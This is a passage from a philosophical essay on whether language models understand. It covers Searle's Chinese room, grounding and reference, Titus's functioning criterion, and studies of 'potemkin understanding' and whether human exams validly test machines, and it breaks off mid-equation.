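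It is less clear how far the credit extends beyond that part of mathematics. When a person proves a great theorem, we assume she has many other abilities, because human abilities tend to occur together. GPT-5.6 Sol gives us reason not to assume the same of machines. It proved the conjecture but scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games in the standard setup. In one game, no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level. OpenAI then changed two settings, so that the model kept its earlier reasoning and condensed long histories, and it completed all six levels. The model evidently had the ability, but nobody could have inferred that from the proof. Even if a system has proved a theorem or scored 100% on a set of games, we still need a large random sample of the ordinary questions people ask it to learn how often it gives ridiculous answers. Where a mathematician worked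 with the model, the understanding may belong partly to the pair.

The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, accepted much of this evidence. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he calls the system impressive and grants that it builds symbolic models of the games it plays. He still questions how robust that ability is and expects many failures on open-ended tasks in the real world. Further tests could answer both points. He also regrets that outsiders know so little about how Astra works. People who think understanding is nothing more than performance can treat this as a gap in the evidence about what Astra will do next, but for those who think understanding requires something more, no score on these tests could make up for not knowing how the system works.

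## Whether to require consciousness, a body or contact with the world

People who think no test score could be enough to show understanding have to say what a high-scoring system might still lack. Some say it lacks conscious experience. Others say its words have no connection with what they are supposed to be about, perhaps because it has no senses or body. Titus (2024) argues instead, in *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, that the meanings of the words play no part in how the system works. A critic can hold all of these views, but each needs its own argument, and each would also deny understanding to some things other than computers.

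### Searle's Chinese room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle published the best-known argument that running a program can't produce understanding. He imagines himself alone in a room with a book of instructions in English. People outside push slips of paper with Chinese characters under the door. Searle knows no Chinese, but by following the instructions he can match the characters by shape and send others back. His replies are so good that the people outside think they are writing to a Chinese speaker. The argument has three steps:

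1. Searle does everything that a computer does when it runs the same program.
2. He doesn't understand Chinese, and following the instructions doesn't make him understand it.
3. So running the program wouldn't make a computer understand Chinese either.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle concluded that a program may make a computer appear to understand language but could not give it real understanding. This conclusion is fairly narrow. Searle accepted that machines can understand, because he thought that people are machines of a kind. He held that understanding depends on physical powers of the brain, and that any machine with the same powers would understand too.

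One of the objections Searle discusses in the same paper is the systems reply. It says that the man is only one part of the system, like a computer's processor, and that the whole system may understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answers that the man could memorise the instructions and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. This answer assumes that a man understands whatever a system inside him understands, which a defender of the systems reply will deny. If someone asked the man in English what the last message was about, he would say he had no idea, but he would write a correct answer if the question were in Chinese. His answer in English doesn't settle whether the process that produces the Chinese answers amounts to understanding.

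The scale of the work makes the man's own understanding even weaker evidence about whether the system understands. To run a language model with 100 billion adjustable numbers by hand, he would have to do roughly 100 billion multiplications for every token. At one a second, each token would take him more than 3,000 years. Each step would be as small a part of the whole as a chemical event in one brain cell, and nobody expects such an event to understand Chinese. The system might still understand nothing, but we couldn't find that out by asking the man whether he understands Chinese.

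The robot reply puts the computer inside a robot with a camera and arms, so that its symbols have some connection with real objects. Searle points out that anyone who makes this reply already concedes that manipulating symbols is not enough. He adds that the robot would make no difference to the man in the room. Some of the slips he receives would come from the camera, and some of those he sends out would move the arms, but he wouldn't know it. Searle's first point is a good one against anyone who thought the program alone was sufficient. His second depends on what the man understands, so it is only as good as his answer to the systems reply.

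In the brain-simulator reply, the program copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagines the man opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes, with one junction for each connection between neurons. He thinks it's obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. His requirement therefore excludes even a working copy of a Chinese speaker's brain that reproduces only the pattern of firing. But he never identified which physical powers of neurons matter, so we can't apply his requirement to Block's Martians or to any other creature with unfamiliar chemistry.

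Most philosophers agree with Searle that the room doesn't understand Chinese. *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, by Bourget and Chalmers, collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *What philosophers believe 2020 edition* (2021), a blog post about the results, 67% said that the room doesn't understand and 18% said that it does. The post also reports that 33% were functionalists about consciousness. Unless very different people answered the two questions, many functionalists must have declined to say that the room understands. Some of them may think that a book of rules is the wrong kind of program, in which case their answer doesn't support requiring biology or consciousness.

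### Requiring experience

The room is persuasive partly because we imagine being the man and notice that nothing ever makes sense to us. Goldstein and Stanovsky isolate this element with Z, their name for the chatbot that succeeds on every possible test, which they add seems to have no subjective experience. Z is the chatbot version of a philosophical zombie, an imaginary being physically identical to a person but with no experiences. People who say that Z understands are using the functional definition, which concerns only performance. Those who disagree want what Goldstein and Stanovsky call conscious understanding, which also requires subjective experience. Goldstein and Stanovsky trace much of the dispute among AI researchers to this difference and don't choose between the definitions.

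Their second definition is too weak for most people who care about experience, because it doesn't require the experience to have anything to do with the task. If a chess program had a constant faint sensation of warmth and no other experience, it would count as consciously understanding chess. A better account has to connect the experience with what the system understands.

David Bourget, one of the survey's editors, proposed such a connection in 2017. His example is a person who sees no colours. She may believe that ripe tomatoes are red, because everybody says so, without fully grasping what she believes. This could be true even if she were an expert on colour vision who drew all the right inferences, so Bourget concludes that consciousness explains grasping better than inference does. The example favours his view, though, because redness is largely a matter of how things look. It is much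 harder to say which experience somebody would need in order to grasp that 17 is a prime number or that a contract has expired.

The experience that Bourget has in mind is different from the feeling of having understood. That feeling is unreliable, as the helicopter example suggested. In the same research, people lowered their ratings of their own understanding after trying to write out how a device worked. Understanding could still consist partly in some other experience.

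Understanding persists when there is no relevant experience. A surgeon in dreamless sleep still understands anatomy, so anyone who requires consciousness should require a capacity for experience rather than experience at every moment. Even this weaker requirement excludes more than AI. A community of scientists may understand how a particle accelerator works although no member understands all of it, and the community presumably has no experience of its own. People also grasp some things unconsciously. English speakers notice that "a red big ball" sounds wrong, usually without being aware of any rule.

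Goldstein and Stanovsky also consider the objection that Z is impossible because nothing could do so well without being conscious. If that is right, success on every test would prove consciousness, and any system that achieved it would be classified the same way under both definitions. The classifications would still differ for systems that succeed at only some tasks, as all existing systems do.

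### The dictionary and the octopus

A critic can set consciousness aside and still doubt that a language model's words are about anything. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called this worry the symbol grounding problem. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) retells his example of a learner who knows no language and tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads only to more unfamiliar characters. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that language models face a similar problem. A model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and training gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. The vectors therefore contain a lot of information about how words relate to one another, but a relation between two words doesn't by itself connect either of them to a thing.

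Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, turn the worry into an argument that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning:

1. The meaning of an expression is its relation to something outside language, namely what a speaker wants to communicate with it.
2. Text contains the expressions but not the things outside language.
3. Nobody can learn a relation from only one side of it.
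4. So a system whose training data is only text can't learn meaning.

They illustrate the argument with two people stranded on separate islands who exchange messages by underwater cable. An extremely intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns of the messages without seeing the islands, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. It can manage small talk. But when the other person sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it can only send back something like "Cool idea, great job!" because it has no idea what coconuts or ropes are. When she is running from a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it can't help her.

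This argument has not predicted the behavior of language models well. In 2019 Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, an early model, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that more recent models often give plausible answers to such questions. Bender and Koller could fairly reply that today's chatbots have learned from more than text, since people have rated their answers and many also take images, but then their argument doesn't apply to those chatbots.

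The third step is doubtful even for text alone, because what people write depends on what the world is like. People tend to recount events in the order they happened, and words for things that occur together tend to appear together. Bender and Koller also give the example of a model trained on all public Java code, with no examples of what the programs do when they run. But public code often includes tests that state the correct output for a given input, so a learner that used those tests would have some written information about what the programs do.

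A requirement of direct contact would also exclude a lot of human understanding. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, and nobody alive has met Napoleon. A critic can answer that these people have seen metals and met other human beings, so their words connect with the world somewhere. Requiring only some connection of this kind is more plausible, but theories of reference give reasons to doubt even this weaker requirement.

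### Reference through other people

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends largely on its history in a community, and much less on what the individual speaker knows or has experienced. In their example, Luke has read just one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which wrongly credits him with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke repeats the sentence in a text message. He has said something false about Peano, so his word "Peano" refers to Peano, even though the only substantial thing he believes about the man is true of Gödel. If ants crawling in the sand traced the same sentence, their marks would refer to nobody, because the ants, unlike Luke, don't belong to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

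A speaker who can't tell an elm from a beech still refers to elms when she says "elm", because she relies on people who can. So the fact that a language model has never seen an elm doesn't by itself show that it can't refer to elms. That depends on whether the model belongs to the community of speakers, which Mandelkern and Linzen leave open. They think membership may depend on whether a model can have a minimal intention to use words as others do, like the one a small child has but can't describe.

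They also imagine Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the outside world is a screen that displays text and sends messages in response to his brainwaves. If he learned to write messages like "Get me out of here!", most people would say that he had joined our community and that his words referred to things outside. His case counts against the weaker requirement of contact, since he has no experience of metals, trees or human faces for his words to connect with. However, he differs from a language model in that he has a human brain and presumably wants to get out.

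Reference may be even easier to achieve. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), argue that a generated word can inherit its reference through a causal chain going back to the training text. Their argument covers even a very simple program that picks single words by how often they occur. If it prints "Shakespeare", the word refers to Shakespeare because the word did in the training text. Nobody would say that this program understands anything about Shakespeare. If they are right, reference may be necessary for understanding but is not sufficient.

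Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, agrees that a model can inherit reference from human use but thinks that a historical link alone leaves too much unexplained, such as how a model tells Paris in France from Paris in Texas. Rhee suggests that we decide what other people are referring to from a pattern of use, in which they draw distinctions, accept corrections, and return to the same topic later under another description. We can look for the same pattern in a model. Rhee denies that finding it would establish human understanding, but it would distinguish the model from the program that prints "Shakespeare" by chance.

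### Giving internal states a function

Coelho Mollo and Millière require more than inherited reference. They distinguish five meanings of "grounding", including links between words and sensations, links between words and other words, and agreement between speakers. They argue that only referential grounding, a connection between a representation and the thing it represents, solves Harnad's problem. On their account, an internal state has this connection when it carries information about the thing, as smoke carries information about fire, and has the function of carrying it. The state gets that function when evolution, learning or training keeps it because it carries that information.

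The second condition makes error possible. A heart has the function of pumping blood because past hearts survived by pumping it, so a heart that doesn't pump is malfunctioning. Some cells in the visual system likewise have the function of detecting edges, so one that fires when there is no edge misrepresents the scene. Smoke has no such function, so smoke without fire doesn't misrepresent anything.

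Language models can meet the first condition indirectly, through the people who wrote the training text. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that models can meet the second through the later stage of training, when developers reward accurate answers. This training preserves internal states that carry information about the world because that information helps the model answer accurately. More tentatively, they argue that learning to predict text can also preserve such states in limited domains such as board games, where keeping track of the board is an efficient way to predict the next move.

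Titus had already doubted that the later training does so much. InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, gave about twice as many truthful answers as GPT-3 on one benchmark, but nearly all of the gain came from replies like "I have no comment" where the older model would have made a mistake. When OpenAI released ChatGPT, it also acknowledged that this stage of training had no source of truth, since it relied on what human raters preferred. This is a serious problem for the argument as applied to those models. It is less serious for newer ones, because developers now also reward answers that a computer can check, for example by running code the model has written. The reward then depends on what really happens and not only on what a rater believes.

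Some objections concern the conditions themselves. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but says the problem is still unsolved. When Coelho Mollo and Millière summarised their argument in a 2026 blog post, a reader replied that engineers also choose the internal states of an automatic controller, such as one that keeps a tank at a steady temperature, because those states guide successful behaviour. This comparison would damage their argument if they thought meeting the conditions was sufficient for understanding, but they say explicitly that it isn't. A cell that detects edges doesn't understand edges, and they don't claim that language models understand what their states represent.

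Requiring a history also has the odd consequence that two identical networks can differ in whether their states are grounded. Suppose somebody fills a new network with random numbers that happen to match those of a fully trained model exactly. The two networks would give the same answers to every question, but Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the untrained one would have no grounded states, because no training selected them. For the same reason, if lightning in a swamp created an exact duplicate of a person, the duplicate would at first have no thoughts about anything. Many people find this hard to believe, and someone who needs medical advice might reasonably not care which of the two networks gave it.

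On this account, a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. SayCan, a robot system, used a language model to break an instruction into steps that the robot could carry out. The language model learned nothing from whether the robot succeeded, so Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the robot's body added nothing to the model's grounding. By contrast, in newer systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, the same network processes images, language and movement, and training keeps internal states that help it to move objects successfully. The body then gives those states a further connection with the world. A body may also be a very good way to learn about things that text describes badly, such as how hard to grip an egg, so a system without one might be expected to do worse on some targets. Whether a system has a body is therefore evidence about what it understands, but having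 one is not part of what understanding is.

### Titus's criterion

Under Titus's Functioning Criterion, a system with semantic understanding works in ways that we can explain causally by what its internal states mean and how those meanings are related. If a person hears that the shop shuts at five and hurries, the meaning of the sentence helps explain why she hurries. Titus presents the criterion as a necessary condition and allows that there may be others, such as consciousness. She also accepts that physical or mathematical properties alone may produce the system's behaviour at the lowest level, as they do in a brain.

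Titus argues that language models fail the criterion. Both sides accept that the way words occur together correlates closely with what they mean, because people use words meaningfully. A system sensitive only to the placement of words would therefore produce a lot of text that looked meaningful. Titus calls this explanation of the models' output the Statistical Hypothesis, and she prefers it as the simpler one unless there is evidence that the models are also sensitive to meaning.

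One of Titus's examples is a well-known problem about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. People tend to think Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In 2017 Sudeep Bhatia found the same pattern in three simple models that represent words as vectors. The vector for Linda's description was closer to the one for "feminist bank teller" than to the one for "bank teller". He suggested that people might reason in a similar way. Titus replies that descriptions like Linda's occur more often near the word "feminist" than near "bank teller", so the models could produce this result without being sensitive to what a feminist is. She extends the point to GPT-3, which could find the main idea of a text it summarizes by relying on cues such as the phrase "I will argue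 that".

Some people reply that meaning is just a pattern in how words are used, so anything sensitive to the pattern is already sensitive to meaning. Titus objects that people are sensitive to tables and chairs as well as to the words "table" and "chair", and that a theory on which only the words matter would deny that people have the understanding we normally credit them with.

The more promising reply is that a network trained to predict words may have become sensitive to meaning because that sensitivity improves its predictions. Titus accepts that this is possible and that showing it requires evidence from inside the system. However, her case for treating the Statistical Hypothesis as the default is weaker than her criterion. The hypothesis is simple to state, but it doesn't specify which statistics a large model uses. A long conversation about a new problem is unlikely to closely match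 anything in the training text, so "the statistics of word placement" has to include very abstract patterns. Some of those patterns may be usable only by a system that keeps track of people, objects and events. The statistical and semantic explanations might then both be true at different levels, just as neurons and beliefs can both explain why somebody hurries to the shop.

To meet the criterion, evidence has to come from cases where the two explanations predict different things. Titus describes a method in which researchers propose a causal model of how the system works, look for internal states that correspond to its parts, and then change those states to see whether the behaviour changes as the model predicts. She says the proposed model must also do better than a rival built from word statistics. She was unconvinced by a 2021 study that applied the method to a network called BERT, partly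 because the researchers had first trained BERT on hand-labelled examples of the structure they were looking for.

In a simple experiment, a model might read a story in which Anna puts a key in a blue box and then moves it to a red one. The story then mentions the blue box five more times. Word association favours "blue", while the meaning of the story favours "red". Suppose the model answers "red" and researchers find an internal state that seems to represent the key's location. They change this state to represent a green box instead. If the semantic explanation is right, the model should now say that the key is in the green box, that Anna should open that box, and that a thief who stole the red box would not get the key. It should do the same when the story uses different names and wording. A rival explanation based on word statistics would also have to predict all of these changes.

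A perfect result would show that the state works as a representation of the key's place in the story. But changing a state inside the model can't show that "key" refers to keys. To show that, we would still need facts about where the word came from. Coelho Mollo and Millière also raise the possibility that a model's states represent real features of the world that don't match any human concept. Such a model might function as it does because of what its states mean and still not understand our words in the sense we give them.

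Titus's criterion excludes a person who recites a speech phonetically in a language she doesn't know. It doesn't require a body or a particular material, so it is lenient in the functional sense, although Titus uses it to reach a negative verdict about ChatGPT. She based that verdict on the evidence available in 2023 and expected that better methods could change it.

### Which requirements researchers can test

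There is no accepted test for consciousness in machines. Goldstein and Stanovsky suggest learning from neuroscientists, who look for patterns of brain activity that accompany conscious experience, mainly by comparing brain activity with what people say they experience. A language model's statements about its experience can't be used as evidence in the same way, because it learned to talk about experience from human writing. No test of behaviour could distinguish Z from a conscious chatbot that gave the same answers. A person who requires consciousness can therefore have a definite view of what understanding is and still be unable to say whether a particular system has it.

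Contact with the world is easier to check. Anyone with access to a system can find out whether it has a camera or a body, and the developer's records would show what it learned from and what its training rewarded. The history that Coelho Mollo and Millière require can be checked only through such records, because the lucky network would pass every test that the trained one passed. Membership of a community of speakers depends partly on what we count as membership, so people could still disagree about whether a model was a speaker even if they had more data on how it uses and corrects its words.

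Titus's criterion is the most open to experiment, because it predicts what will happen when researchers change a system's internal states. Researchers can also test whether a model's explanations fit the world, which doesn't require looking inside the model. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, counts an explanation as grounded if the cause it names matches the changes that researchers then measure. He tested language models on improving the settings of a compiler, which turns code into machine instructions, and on improving the settings for training a machine-learning model.

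In the compiler task, where the models could observe little of what determined the result, their actions succeeded 31 percentage points more often than their explanations were right. In the other task, where they could observe much more, their explanations were right 30 points more often than their actions succeeded. The estimate of the total difference is imprecise (95% confidence interval 33 to 91 points), and the tasks differed in other ways. Still, a tester who measured only actions or only explanations would have misjudged the models in one of the tasks. A model could also pass both measures when everything it knew about compilers came from text, so passing them doesn't show whether understanding requires more direct contact with the world.

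## Whether human exams are valid tests for machines

A student who passes a good exam in game theory can normally handle many problems that weren't on the paper. Developers also give human exams to their models. *Position* (Sühr, Dorner et al., 2025) cites OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which compared the model's results on the SAT, the GRE and other exams with those of human candidates. Readers naturally conclude that the model, like a student, can handle many problems that weren't on the exam. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa et al., 2025) argues that this conclusion is justified only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people.

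### Keystone sets and potemkins

An exam can ask about only a few of the endless possible haiku. Mancoridis and colleagues think exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in a small number of consistent ways. Someone who believes that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a single poem is enough to reveal the mistake.

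They express the idea mathematically:

- X is the set of all strings (pieces of text) relevant to a concept, including possible definitions and possible examples.
- An interpretation is a function f that labels each string in X as valid (1) or invalid (0).
- f* is the one correct interpretation.
- F_h is the set of interpretations that a human might have.
- F_l is the set of interpretations that a language model might have.

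A keystone set, S, is a minimal set of strings such that any interpretation in F_h that agrees with f* on all of S is f* itself. A person who gets everything in S right has therefore understood the concept. "Minimal" means that removing any string from S would break this guarantee. A model has potemkin understanding if it agrees with f* on all of S but disagrees with it somewhere else in X. Each string where they disagree is a potemkin. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

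Leap years are a simple example. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a century year must be divisible by 400. Suppose people get this rule wrong in only two ways. Some think every fourth year is a leap year, and others think century years never are. Suppose also that a model labels every century year correctly but mislabels some scattered non-century years, including 2072. In the table, 1 means the interpretation accepts the year as a leap year.

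| Interpretation | 1900 | 2000 | 2024 | 2072 | Result of an exam on 1900 and 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (f*) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Passes |
| Human misreading: every fourth year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Fails on 1900 |
| Human misreading: never a century year | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Fails on 2000 |
| Model's misreading | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Passes |

Asking whether 1900 and 2000 are leap years forms a keystone set, because both questions are needed to catch the two ways people misread the rule. A teacher whose pupil answered both correctly would not need to ask about 2072. The model also answers both correctly but gets 2072 wrong, an error called a potemkin.

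Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that keystone sets are valid tests for models if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do (F_l = F_h). They also conclude that a model with potemkin understanding, which answers the keystone questions correctly but doesn't understand the concept, shows that the sets are not valid. They don't claim that exam scores are meaningless, since a score on a random sample of questions still predicts the score on others from the same source. The doubtful inference is that a model can also do whatever else a person with the same score could do.

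### Models that define a concept but misuse it

In one of their examples, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when it had to complete the third line of a poem whose first line ended in "out", it chose "soft". When asked whether the two words rhyme, it correctly said they don't.

To find out how common this is, Mancoridis and colleagues treated a correct definition as the keystone. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory (the mathematics of strategic choice) and 11 psychological biases. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Whenever a model had defined a concept correctly, they checked whether it could use the concept in three kinds of task:

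- Classifying: deciding whether an example is a true instance of the concept, such as whether two words form a slant rhyme (a near rhyme).
- Generating: producing an instance that meets some extra constraints.
- Editing: changing an example so that it becomes an instance or stops being one, for example by filling a gap in a haiku.

They report a potemkin rate for each task, which is the rate of wrong answers about concepts the model had defined correctly. For classifying, they doubled the error rate, because a model that guessed would be right half the time. On their scale, 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than guessing. The overall rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. Since only the classifying rate was doubled, 0.55 means that about 27.5% of the answers were wrong, while 0.40 really does mean 40%. (The conference version by Mancoridis and colleagues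 prints 0.44 as the overall rate for classifying, which can't be the average, since no model's own rate was below 0.47.)

The scaling has confused readers. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that doubling makes the numbers look bigger, and then halves all of them. The result is about 20% for generating and editing, which is half the true figure.

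The averages combine very different results. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every generating task in game theory, though neither had more than nine. Claude 3.5 made no mistakes in generating or editing examples of psychological biases. DeepSeek-R1's scaled error rate in classifying examples was 0.18 for game theory (9% raw errors) and 0.82 for psychological biases (41%).

The other experiment, which was automated and used nine models, began with a check for incoherence. Each model wrote five true and five false instances of every concept, then judged in a separate conversation whether each one was an instance. The scaled rate of disagreement was 0.22, which means the models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time. The rate was 0.64 for GPT-4o, but 0.03 for o3-mini and 0.04 for DeepSeek-R1, both of which reason at length before answering.

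Mancoridis and colleagues then extended the method to questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark covering many school and university subjects. When a model answered a question correctly, it had to write five more questions on the same concept, answer them, and write a subtly wrong version of each answer. The same model then graded the answers in a separate conversation. The researchers counted each grade that differed from the expected one as a potemkin. The scaled rate was 0.62, meaning that about 31% of grades were unexpected.

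They call this a lower bound. If the model rejects its own wrong answer, it misunderstood the concept when it answered. If it rejects its own right answer, it misunderstood the concept when it graded. If it accepts a wrong answer that it had given as right, it also misunderstood the concept, but the method doesn't count that mistake.

### Weaknesses in the evidence

A definition is a keystone only if everyone who can give it can also use the concept. The LessWrong post denies that everyone can, since students memorise definitions to pass exams. If that is right, a person can also define a slant rhyme and fail to recognise one, so the models' mistakes are not potemkins in the technical sense. Even so, the mistakes are a reason not to trust a good definition alone as evidence of understanding.

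Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They tried larger keystone sets, which required a correct definition and up to four correct classifications, and counted a model as understanding the concept only if it also answered ten further questions correctly. The proportion that did so rose from 0.19 with the definition alone to 0.40 with four classifications. Those figures look low partly because ten correct answers in a row is a demanding standard. A system with a 91% chance of getting each question right would meet it only 39% of the time.

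The researchers didn't give people the same tasks, which would be the obvious way to settle the matter. Their evidence that people would do better is qualitative: selected mistakes that a person who understood the concept seems very unlikely to make. Some of these are convincing. For example, GPT-4o stated the rule that any two sides of a triangle must together be longer than the third, but then couldn't name a possible length for the missing side when the others were 7 and 2. Any number between 5 and 9 would have been correct.

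Other tasks were much harder. One required a game with three options for each player, no repeated numbers, and an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes (outcomes where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse). Many economics students who understand Pareto optimality would get this wrong at the first attempt. The literary tasks included requirements unrelated to the concept, such as avoiding adjectives or using the word "gravity". For psychological biases, the correct label was the majority vote of three psychologists about a Reddit post, and a model might reasonably disagree with that vote. The classification rates were highest in that domain.

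Another problem with the self-grading experiment is that the grading can be wrong, as it is in the paper's own example. Claude correctly answered a question about second cousins, then wrote another about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers. It answered that they would be third cousins, but rejected this answer when grading it. The answer was right, because the grandchildren of brothers are second cousins and the great-grandchildren are third cousins.

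Mancoridis and colleagues would still count this as a misunderstanding, and for cousins that seems fair. In general, though, grading requires more than a grasp of the concept. The model was instructed to accept an answer only if it and all its reasoning were completely correct, and the deliberate errors were supposed to be subtle. A good teacher will miss some subtle errors. Suppose a model answered 95% of the questions correctly and misgraded 28% of both right and wrong answers. It would then fail about 30% of its own answers, although only 5% were wrong. A rate of 31% therefore doesn't show how often a model would misuse the concept in ordinary work.

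The original MMLU question also seems a poor keystone. A person who picks the right answer from four options may have guessed, so no teacher would infer from one such answer that a pupil had understood the concept.

Incoherence fits the framework poorly, because an interpretation gives each string one label. A model that offers a pair of words as a slant rhyme and later denies that they rhyme doesn't have a single interpretation, right or wrong. A probability for each label would describe its answers better. We would then want to know how often the model goes wrong, which calls for a random sample of the uses that matter.

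### The gap in later models

The models in these experiments date from early 2025 or before. Later studies have used different tasks, so they don't show whether the original rates have fallen. Several do measure the gap between stating and applying knowledge.

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know, believe or want. It uses 1,147 two-sentence stories, written with the help of language models and each approved by three human checkers. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. A model has to say whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and whether paying was reasonable. GPT-5, the newest model in the current version of the paper, answered 98.5% of the questions about knowledge correctly, but only 64.4%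 of those about behaviour and 40.0% of those about reasonableness.

Guessing would have scored 50%, so 40.0% suggests a consistent mistake. The models seem to judge Mary by what the reader knows. In another story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away because the toolbox was dangerous. Gu and colleagues report that people are more consistent than the models across the three kinds of question. A reminder closes most of the gap for some models. When the prompt included the model's own earlier answer about what the character knew, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on reasonableness rose from 24.9% to 84.1%, but GPT-4o's reached only 42.2%.

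In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), Saxena, Janzen and Maaß found an even larger gap in Llama-3.1-8B. On the same stories, it was right about the characters' knowledge 99.4% of the time and about their behaviour 28.9% of the time. A reminder raised the behaviour score to 63.2%. Solved examples raised it to 66.0%, but lowered the score on reasonableness from 26.2% to 14.0%. The gap was much smaller on a second set of stories, and on a third, one model did better on behaviour than on knowledge. All three models in the study were small, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, and Saxena and colleagues leave open whether the gap persists in leading models. They also mention research on people with certain clinical conditions, who can identify what others believe but have trouble using this to predict others' behaviour. So people can show this gap too, even if it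 is unusual among them.

Evidence about leading models also comes from engineering. In October 2026, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, tested 12 models on problems that included some impossible ones, in which the stated load was greater than the load at which the beam would collapse. Yang and Wang also asked ten separate questions about the limits alone, five about the collapse load of a beam and five about the speed at which a spinning disk would burst. Opus 5 answered all ten accurately but rejected only 1 of 20 impossible beams. It reported the rest as "solved", often after stating that the load was too great. When asked only whether the load was possible, it rejected all 20 impossible beams in a new set, and all 20 impossible disks in a similar test about spinning too fast.

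This apparent potemkin came partly from the form of the question. A beam problem asked for four quantities, and a single label had to cover all four, even though three still had valid answers. In a further test on the original beams, Opus 5 rejected 3 of 20 under the usual instructions, 10 with clearer instructions about when to decline, and 14 when each quantity had its own label. The improvement did not carry over reliably to new problems. A student might also calculate all four quantities without checking whether the beam would stand, but it's harder to imagine a student writing that the beam has collapsed and then marking the problem solved.

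Some newer models didn't have this trouble. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol rejected all 70 impossible problems, GPT-6-Astra rejected 69, and none of the three rejected any of the 70 possible ones. Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon also answered all ten questions about the limits accurately, but Haiku rejected only 7 of the 20 impossible beams and Gemini only 3, though Gemini gave no answer for 15 of them. So not all language models fail this way, but a newer model may still do so. Success with beams and disks is also weak evidence about how a model would handle rhyme schemes or Mary.

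Leading models can also use definitions that differ from the ordinary ones. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra on questions about documents such as contracts, which often give familiar words special meanings. A model would answer wrongly without the contract's definition and correctly with it. A short definition drafted from the source raised accuracy to 95%, compared with 71% for one the model wrote from general knowledge. Many of the errors therefore came from missing information, not from an inability to apply a definition.

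*KLEAR* (2026) separates the two causes more directly, using questions in Korean that need the same knowledge but differ in how much work it takes to apply it. None of the eight models did better on the questions that required the most application than on those one level below. When the prompt supplied the necessary knowledge, accuracy on the hardest level was still between 62.7% and 94.3%. Supplying statements about how to apply the knowledge added between 2.9 and 15.3 percentage points. Applying knowledge is evidently a separate difficulty for the models, but it is for people too, which is why textbooks have exercises as well as definitions, so these results don't show that the models' misunderstandings are unlike ours.

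### Exams designed for machines

Even if models do misunderstand in their own ways, an exam could still work for them. The condition F_l = F_h is sufficient but much stronger than necessary. An exam S is valid for models as long as every interpretation in F_l other than f* differs from f* on at least one question in S. This could be true even if F_l contained many misreadings that no human has ever had.

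In the leap-year example, adding 2072 to the exam is enough, because the three years together detect both human misreadings and the model's. If the model had instead been wrong about 1900 for some non-human reason, the original exam would still have detected the error. If models made only one of the two human mistakes, F_l would be smaller than F_h, but the original exam would still work.

One potemkin, where a model passes an exam without understanding the concept, doesn't make the exam worthless. Suppose half of all models understand the concept and all of them pass, along with 10% of the rest. Then about 91% of the models that pass understand it. Mancoridis and colleagues show that a correct definition was much weaker evidence of understanding than this for the models they tested.

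Psychologists face a similar problem when they give a test to a new group of people, and Sühr and colleagues want AI researchers to adopt their methods. A test is measurement invariant if people with the same level of a trait have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. An arithmetic test full of long stories may not be, because a poor reader can score lower than a good reader who is no better at arithmetic. In a simple model, the score on question i is

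s_i = a_i + b_i t + e_i,

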